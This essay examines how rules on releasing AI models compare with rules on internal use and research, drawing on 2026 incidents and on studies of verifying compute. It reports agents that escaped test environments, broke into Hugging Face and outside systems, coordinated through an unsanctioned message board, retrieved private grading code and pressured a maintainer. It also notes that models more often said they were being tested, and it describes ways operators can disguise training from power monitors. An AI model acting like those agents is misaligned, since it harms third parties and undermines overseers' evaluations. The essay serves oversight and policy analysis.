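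Unreleased models can also affect people who never use them. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The conjecture said that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it only continuously, and that the main result has a proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

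A ban on all model releases would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI could have published the papers without ever releasing the model. New mathematics about spheres is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a company could distribute software or chip designs produced by an internal model in the same way.

### When tests reached real systems

All three versions of the rule in this debate let developers test their own models. Incidents between July and September 2026 showed that such tests often affected computers other than those set aside for them, so allowing tests is less safe than it may seem. Johnson describes how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments that summer and in some cases broke into real systems.

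In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI also reported that five agents had run commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

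In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI had been training models with access to the message board for months, and noticed only after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company can therefore face legal action over the conduct of a model it has not sold to anyone.

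Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In each, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged that the misconfiguration did not fully excuse the models, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

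The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports what happened when the institute's researchers later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent. When the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful.

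The replay rules out the reassuring explanation that the model attacked only because it believed the target was fictional. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often. But they more often said they were being tested, so it is hard to know how far the improvement would carry over to real work.

Someone who wants to regulate only release could reply that bad engineering caused these incidents. The UK institute ran its test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's tests were online by mistake. If the testers had disconnected their machines and checked the connections properly, the incidents would not have affected most of the people they did. A regulator could require these precautions without restricting research much.

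This reply is fairly convincing for tests that can run on a sealed network, but much less so for the rest. The OpenAI agents that reached the company's own research computers would still have been a problem even if those computers had been offline. Isolation also prevents some tests from measuring part of what they are meant to measure, such as how an agent behaves with real tools and accounts.

Isolating a model is even harder once staff rely on it. An engineer's coding agent needs access to the company's code, and an agent that runs experiments needs access to the computers that run them. A company can therefore realistically keep a model in a sealed laboratory for experiments, but it can't seal the model off from the systems it is meant to work on.

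### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic's November announcements are a useful case because the company restricted several stages of a model's life separately. Rojas and Johnson report four restrictions, each of which left related work running:

| Activity | What Anthropic held back | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| General release | New frontier models, until filters against misuse improve | Sale of existing models |
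| Internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model during further testing | Limited use of that model |
| Pretraining | The next model, by at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and development |
| Capabilities research | Use of each new frontier model for its first 14 days | Research with earlier models |

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay, and the company may extend it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

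The six-week delay may postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two to three days. This is the median estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The model assumes that other research and development continues during the six weeks. Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect.

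Forty-two days of waiting could shrink to two or three, partly because a company can keep improving the models it has already pretrained. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss a different restriction, a cap on how well pretrained models may perform, but much of their reasoning applies here. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Meanwhile, staff can keep discovering better training methods. These accumulate as an "overhang", progress the company has made but not yet used, and the company can apply all of it once the large run begins.

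Amodei is more optimistic about the delay. Rojas quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research will make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The two views don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic's next model could arrive several weeks late while a dangerous capability, which may depend on several later models, arrives only a few days late.

The 14-day wait looks more effective in these forecasts, even though it is shorter. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model,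 so their estimate isn't independent confirmation.

The wait can add up to more than 14 days because it applies again to each new frontier model. It still slows research less than a complete stop would, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the commitment hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Six complete stops of 14 days would total 84 days, so these waits would delay research by less than that.

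All these figures depend on a model of a kind of progress nobody has yet observed, and Lifland calls the waiting-period estimates highly uncertain. The comparison between the two measures is probably more reliable than the number of days. Delaying one large training run leaves most research untouched, while a wait before using each new model slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

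The wording of the 14-day commitment leaves much to Anthropic's judgement. The commitment covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities" and research "aimed at" improving future models. Staff could presumably use a new model for security work from the first day, even if the resulting tools later made training faster.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Its shares rose by roughly 7 per cent after the announcement, Nolan reports, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Both explanations fit the public evidence, and only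 someone with access to the company's computing records could determine which is right.

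## What can an inspector observe?

General release is the easiest breach to observe, because a developer selling a banned model would need every customer to keep it secret. If each of n outside users independently exposes the service with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.001, the chance of detection is about 10 per cent with 100 users, 63 per cent with 1,000 and over 99.9 per cent with 10,000.

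The formula assumes that users act independently, which is often false in a restricted release. Suppose 1,000 people at ten partner companies have access, but their contracts forbid them to discuss it and each company's lawyers decide whether to tell the regulator. If each of those ten decisions has the same 0.001 probability of exposing the service, the chance of detection falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. Foreign customers may not know that the service breaks another country's law, or their own government may approve of their using it. p could then be close to zero for all of them, and adding more customers would barely raise the chance of detection.

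An inspector could also pose as a customer and test the developer's public products. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how to check compliance with rules about large-scale AI, says a dishonest developer might recognise the inspector's prompts or internet address and fake the answers, though it says this may be difficult. These tests would also miss anything the developer doesn't offer to the public.

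Internal deployment has no outside users who could report it, so an inspector has to examine the company's computers or talk to its staff to find it.

### What the computers show

Baker and colleagues think computation is easier to track than the other inputs to AI. Data and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity has many other uses. Advanced AI chips are more specialised, and developing a frontier model requires running thousands of them for months.

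A data centre's own records are the simplest evidence. Cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour, so they know how many chips each customer used and when, but not necessarily what the chips were doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that providers could ask customers to declare their work and compare the declarations with technical data from the machines. It cites classifiers that recognised AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95 per cent accuracy, but cautions that this result may not hold for frontier models in commercial data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that one developer could split its work among several customers who appear unrelated.

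Power use gives a better idea of the type of work. In training, the chips repeatedly process a batch of data, calculate how each weight should change, exchange their results and update the weights. In a large run they do this in step, so power use rises while they compute and falls while they communicate, about once a second. Inference usually has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing. Over hours and days, training looks like a fairly steady industrial load, with thousands of chips running at or near full power, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

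Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect the training rhythm. In a simulated data centre, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them. It raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute observations, which would mean about three a day at a single site. Combining the evidence from many observations cut false alarms to roughly one in a thousand over a whole day.

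The operator could hide some training. The most successful method escaped a full day of monitoring in 13 per cent of simulated runs, but in a small real experiment it nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to the same standard. The bigger limitation is that nobody has yet tested the detector on a real data centre. It also responds to a regular schedule, so repetitive work other than training can set it off.

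Sensors on individual chips can measure much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. An improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises. It caught only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, but adding a check for the brief dip in power when the weights update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

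Chips also have built-in sensors, whose readings are cheaper to collect but easier to fake. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to identify training with about 98 per cent accuracy, though detection fell to 43 per cent for the hardest disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp note that the operator controls the software that reads these sensors. The operator could replay readings from an authorised job while running a different one. An inspector's own probe avoids that problem but requires physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site.

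### Why training and inference are hard to tell apart

Most of these experiments were designed for a different rule and test for secret training on chips whose owner claims to be running inference. A limit on release allows training, so the inspector has to look for secret deployment on chips whose owner claims to be doing research. If research consisted only of training, the inspector could use the same detectors in reverse.

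But research involves a lot of inference too. Researchers run a model to test it, and they also run it during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a bug, and a person or program scores them. The developer then adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and some chips may do only that while others update the weights.

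Measuring how much of a cluster's work is inference doesn't show whether that inference serves research or customers, because a chip does much the same arithmetic for both. Suppose a research cluster spends four hours generating attempts that a model will learn from, for every hour it spends updating the model's weights. A perfect classifier would label 80 per cent of the cluster's work as inference. It would give the same result if the company trained models for a fifth of the time and secretly served customers for the rest. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the classifier would be right in both cases.

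Other technical clues could help an inspector find a training run, but they also don't show who benefits from the inference. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the precision of a chip's calculations can reliably separate training from inference, since developers sometimes train with low-precision numbers too. They think it may be possible within about three years to monitor whether the weights in a chip's memory are changing, which happens repeatedly in training. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest identifying frontier training by the number of chips, their steady use near peak speed and the pattern of communication between them.

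Another kind of detector flags any departure from approved work, so the inspector doesn't need examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a chip drew during its declared work, then flagged whatever looked different. The detector caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used one chip and a small model.

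An inspector could record a laboratory's approved research in the same way and investigate anything else, but research changes all the time, so the inspector would have to keep making new recordings or put up with constant alarms. The approved research would also include inference, which secret deployment could closely resemble. Kimpson also found that an operator that ran training while the inspector was recording approved work could make the detector miss training later without raising any alarm. Every new recording would give a dishonest operator another chance to do this.

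### How much deployment fits inside a research permit?

The difficulty matters because a cluster that can train a frontier model can also run a huge number of copies of it. Suppose a company has a permit to do research on a cluster that can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, but uses it for inference instead of training. Suppose also that inference achieves only a quarter of the training rate, that the model needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token (a word or part of a word), and that each agent produces 50 tokens a second.

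| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training rate | 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 8.64 million seconds | 1.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Inference rate | One quarter of the training rate | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Output | Inference rate ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) | About 7.2 million tokens per second |
| Agents | Output ÷ 50 | About 145,000 at once |

The number of agents depends heavily on the assumptions. If the model needed ten times as much computation per token, the cluster could run only about 14,500 agents, but that would still be a large deployment. A regulator that permits the cluster for research therefore also permits the capacity for deployment, whether or not it intends to.

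A company wouldn't need to misuse the whole cluster either. Even if an inspector could account for 95 per cent of the cluster's inference capacity, the remaining 5 per cent would support about 7,000 agents, several times the roughly 1,200 in OpenAI's message-board incident.

Measuring the traffic that leaves the building wouldn't necessarily reveal a release. If a token averages about four characters of plain text, the entire cluster would produce about 29 megabytes a second, or 230 megabits, which some home broadband connections can carry. That output would easily blend into a large company's normal traffic, and encryption would hide its contents. The destinations would be more informative than the volume, although a company could send the output through a partner or one of its own offices.

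### Six layers of verification

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* was an early proposal for checking compliance with AI rules by monitoring computation. It focused on large training runs. Later researchers credit it with several ideas, including having chips log their activity for later analysis and re-running random parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match.

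Baker and colleagues extend this approach to large-scale inference. They break the inspector's job into four questions:

- Did the company really do the work it declared?
- Did that work comply with the rule?
- Did the company use its known chips for anything else?
- Does it have other chips that it hasn't declared?

A company that wants to cheat can choose the method the inspector is least likely to detect. If the inspector would detect 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters, the company will hide a cluster, and the overall chance of catching it will be about 20 per cent.

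Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which would try to answer all four questions:

| Layer | What it could detect | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The model, data and code that a chip used | Work on a chip whose security someone has broken | Some features exist, but not at the required level of security |
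| Taps on traffic between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Encrypted traffic, or traffic the tap can't reach | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Large amounts of undeclared computation | Small deployments within the margin of error | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis is unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know about and recognise as a breach | A breach by a small, loyal group | Could start with little preparation |
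| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People who lie well or know nothing | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Activity hidden from official inspectors | Well-guarded activity | Already exists, but outsiders may not trust its findings |

Security features inside chips would give an inspector the most detailed information. They could produce a signed certificate showing which model and data a chip had used, and confidential tests could then check whether the work complied with the rule. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

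But a determined government could probably break the current versions. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD security technologies. Some flaws can be fixed only by replacing the chip. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps avoid some of these problems because the inspector can use separate devices that both sides have examined. But for taps to capture all the communication between chips, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in a data centre. A tap further from the chips would be easier to install but would record less.

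Physical sensors are the most practical way to add technical monitoring to existing chips, but they're imprecise. One method that Baker and colleagues propose compares the chip-hours that a company used with the number its declared work should have required:

Expected chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of their maximum speed that the chips achieve. Suppose a company declares 10²⁵ operations on chips that can each perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The work should take about 6.9 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation and about 9.3 million at 30 per cent. If the meters record 9.3 million, the company may have done only the declared work, at 30 per cent, or it may have done that work at 40 per cent and hidden more than two million chip-hours of other work. Real utilisation can range from below 1 per cent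 to around 90 per cent, depending on the task and the hardware, so the inspector would need to understand the company's work quite well to tell the difference.

An inspector's job would be easier if the rule covered only deployment. Baker and colleagues note that the inspector would not need to check the details of other work if they could establish how much computation went to deployment and how much to everything else. Reinforcement learning makes it difficult to divide computation this way.

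The proposals also mainly cover activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Physical sensors could miss small deployments. The chip features and the taps are the most useful technical methods for enforcing a strict limit on release, because they might be able to confirm that a model runs only on approved machines and that the inspector knows about all its uses, but they are also the furthest from being ready.

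Some of the necessary evidence would be cheap to keep. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a month of a large model's input and output text costs on the order of 0.01 per cent as much as processing it. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost, since the records could contain trade secrets and personal information. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the records on computers that both sides have secured, and letting the inspector take away little more than a pass-or-fail result.

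Hidden chips are mainly a problem for international agreements. An inspector could trace chips from the factory and use satellite images to look for data centres, but could miss chips that companies bought before tracing began and data centres that look like other facilities. Hidden chips are less of a problem for a national regulator that is only checking companies with well-known data centres.

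The technical layers were largely untested when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. The experiments with power sensors have since made progress on recognising the type of work a chip is doing. They haven't yet shown that an inspector could account for all the work in a frontier data centre, or that anyone could infer the purpose of that work from power readings.

### Reports, staff and auditors

People can explain what a model was for, which inspectors generally can't learn from physical measurements. The simplest approach is to ask the company. California, New York and the EU's code of practice already require some reporting on internal use. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single format that would satisfy all three. A developer would write a report whenever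 it internally deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model, and explain why the deployment was safe. Developers would share some indicators, such as those for insider threats, mainly with regulators in confidence.

A common format would make it easier to compare companies' reports and notice what one had left out, but it wouldn't by itself show that the reports were true. The company may not know the truth either. In the months before OpenAI noticed its agents' message board, even an honest report from the company would have left it out.

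In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI, and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The recommendation is sensible, but it also means that verification is still largely a plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) is harsher, arguing that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only against flagrant violations. In October 2026 the same group proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported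 in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, but someone would have to check those disclosures too.

Staff could act as a check by reporting breaches. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a serious breach, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. With 30 people, it would be 26 per cent. But their decisions may not be independent, since colleagues share an employer, a culture and often a financial stake in the company.

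These numbers suggest that a company would find it hard to secretly break a ban on internal deployment if hundreds of its engineers used the model. They would all know they were using it, even if some didn't know it was illegal. A violation would be much harder to detect if it involved only a few researchers directing thousands of agents. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could weaken every method that relies on staff, because fewer people would be needed to develop and deploy AI. They suggest showing staff some of what their employer has told the inspector, so that staff can recognise false statements. They also suggest regular meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting channels and financial rewards.

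Embedded evaluators, like those in the draft SAFE AI Act, wouldn't have to wait for someone to come forward. With enough access, an evaluator could look up who had used a model and read what they had asked it to do. The evaluator could then tell a researcher's experiment from a bank's request much more directly than with a power sensor.

However, there would be too much work for people to read in full. The cluster in the example above would produce about 620 billion tokens a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through about 160,000 tokens, so reading everything would take nearly four million people. An evaluator would have to rely on AI tools or on samples.

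Random sampling can be effective even when forbidden sessions are rare. If one session in a thousand is forbidden, an evaluator who checks 3,000 sessions at random has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But the records must be complete, and the evaluator must be able to recognise a forbidden session. A company could defeat even the best sampling plan by running its secret work on chips that kept no records. The physical measurements would be most useful here, because they could show that the records cover nearly all the computation. The evaluator could then work out what that computation was for.

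Auditors outside government could do similar work. CIO Dive reports that California's governor has signed two bills on AI auditing. One sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. The registry should make it easier to find a credible auditor, but the auditor will still need access to the right records.

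The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company for four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
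2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer applies during training, so an auditor who checks it properly should examine unreleased models too.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date they are also supposed to announce a timetable for technical safety controls, with minimum internal standards to follow by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying these controls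 should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits the summer's break-ins but has much less to do with whether a company is using a research model for ordinary work, so an auditor could approve the controls without examining that question.

The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but Stan notes that the auditor has none for finishing the work. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that hired an auditor on time and then withheld its computing records would break no new legal requirement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

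## When does publishing research amount to release?

A rule that allows research will normally let researchers publish it, and some publications disclose most of what the rule is meant to restrict. Researchers might publish a finding, a method, code or a model's weights. The less work a reader still has to do to get a usable system, the closer the publication comes to release.

| Published | What the reader gains | What the reader still needs |
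|---|---|---|
| A finding | Confidence that an approach works | A method, code, data, skilled staff and computation for training |
| A method | A recipe, usually with gaps | Code, data, computation and time to fill the gaps |
| Training code | A program that carries out the method | Data and computation |
| Weights | The trained model | Computers to run it on |

The biggest gap is between publishing code and publishing weights. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, while producing one token takes about 2 × N. Someone who downloads the weights therefore avoids as much computation as producing 3 × D tokens would take. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 30 trillion tokens of output, not counting the computation used in failed experiments.

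Open-weight release is permanent, whatever the researcher's reason for it. A university group might post weights so that others can check its results, but a company can use the same file to build a product. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the group can correct its paper but can't recall the weights that others have downloaded. A research exemption that covered publication in general would therefore exempt the one kind of deployment that nobody can undo, so lawmakers would need to treat weights separately.

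It is harder to say how much a published method gives away. An early language model, GPT-2, provides some of the best evidence.

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and described how it worked, but released only the smallest of four versions. The company worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give OpenAI's account of what followed:

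| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

In the meantime, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger versions. Each signed a non-commercial agreement, used the model through a secure interface, or did both. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fooled people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model.

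Outsiders copied the largest version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released it. One was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had never worked with this type of model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimates that the project took about 200 hours and €600 to €800, plus computing time that Google donated. OpenAI's paper left out some details of the training, so Leahy had to guess them. The copy matched the original in most technical respects but performed significantly worse, as Leahy acknowledged in an *Addendum*.

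Two master's students at Brown University had better results. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no experience in language modelling and used computing worth about $50,000. They adapted the published code for Grover, a similar model, and kept most of its settings. Their copy scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They may have had to guess less than Leahy did because they started with working code, although two attempts are too few to be sure.

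Leahy had planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he decided against it after talking to other researchers. The Brown students published theirs, arguing that many others could do the same work and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Persuading one of the two known replicators was not enough to keep a comparable model from the public.

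The staged release of GPT-2 gave OpenAI nine months to study the risks. Its staff found people discussing misuse online but no sign that they were building anything, and by May there was less discussion. It is unclear how much staging reduced misuse, because GPT-2 may not have been very useful to criminals. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't easily observe governments or sophisticated criminal groups. They concluded that OpenAI could not rely on secrecy once it had described the model and released a smaller version, because motivated people could still replicate the larger versions.

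Copying a published method also gets cheaper over time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, he could train a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests for about $73, so the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million five years later. Frontier models may not follow the same trend, since hobbyists have spent years optimising this task. Still, universities may soon be able to afford methods that only a few companies can afford today.

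### LLaMA and research-only access

Meta tried to share its LLaMA language models only with researchers. On 24 February 2023 it offered the models, which have 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to people at research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. They had to request access and accept a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta said it would approve researchers case by case, CyberScoop reported. But approved users received the weights themselves, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan.

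Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the leaked files, but it couldn't remove every copy because people were also sharing them through BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another. The licence didn't help much either, since those who downloaded the leaked copy had never agreed to it. Guzman (2023) reports in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta nevertheless said it would continue its open research practices.

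Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who later sponsored the federal bill with the custody test, wrote to Meta that June (US Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread, and asked how many researchers had received it and whether the company had considered letting them use it on Meta's own computers instead.

A leak becomes much more likely as the number of recipients grows. If 500 people each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking a model, the chance that none of them does is below 1 per cent. With four recipients, it is 96 per cent. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers removes this risk, but it rules out research that requires changing or inspecting the weights. The developer must still protect its own copy. Solaiman recounts that the image generator Stable Diffusion began as a hosted service and that its weights leaked 12 days later.

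#### Do people obey the licences?

The LLaMA case shows that one leak can defeat a research-only licence, but it doesn't show how ordinary users treat such licences. To study this, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected information on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, then searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for projects that used the more popular models. They found 136,375 projects whose code ran one of these models.

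By one study's rules, 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's licence, usually because the project had a permissive licence that dropped the model's restrictions. Only 6.7 per cent of links from models with a non-commercial licence led to projects that kept that type of licence. For special AI licences, which often forbid particular uses, the figure was 0.4 per cent.

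The headline rate depends heavily on how Jewitt and colleagues interpreted the licences. Two other sets of compatibility rules give rates of 1.1 and 3.2 per cent, though Jewitt and colleagues think those rules miss violations because they weren't designed for AI licences. Non-commercial licences accounted for only about a tenth of the violations the researchers found.

Their method can't show what people did with the models. A student might write a program around a non-commercial model, give the program a permissive licence, and use it only for coursework. The study is good evidence that programmers often fail to pass on a model's restrictions, but weaker evidence that they use research models commercially. Carelessness does seem widespread. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and datasets that major organisations had labelled with permissive licences,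 which impose few conditions. Only seven came with both the licence text and a copyright notice.

### Theft and distillation

Intruders can steal weights that a developer has never shared. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in just over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers can slow this down by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, the same theft would take more than 11 days, which gives security staff more time to notice it.

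A thief who plans to use the model has a strong reason to hide the theft. LLaMA's leak became obvious once the link was on a public forum, but a government that stole a frontier model could run it in secret for years. The developer might comply fully with a ban on release and believe that no one else had the model while a foreign military was using it.

An imitator can also learn from a model without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of doing it to Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

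| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer use |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |

In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced step-by-step examples for another model to learn from. In others, it had Claude grade answers to supply scores for another model's reinforcement learning. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and many requests would have looked harmless on their own, so Anthropic searched for similar prompts across many accounts. When Anthropic banned an account, the services reselling access replaced it.

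Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in this dispute, isn't the only source of evidence. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejects the accusation of wrongdoing and calls distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use.

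Distillation makes the release of a hosted model harder to reverse. A developer can shut down the service, but imitators keep whatever their models have already learned. Distillation also gives governments a reason to restrict release that has little to do with misuse by ordinary customers, because competitors can't train on a model's answers if nobody outside the company can query it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so imitators evidently value access to the latest version. Withholding a new model would deny them its outputs, although they could still distill older ones.

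### Earlier fights over publication

Governments have tried to restrict dangerous publications, with mixed results. Encryption is the closest precedent because the disputed publication was also software. Until 1996 the United States controlled the export of most strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government required a licence, and Bernstein sued in what is usually called *Bernstein v. United States*.

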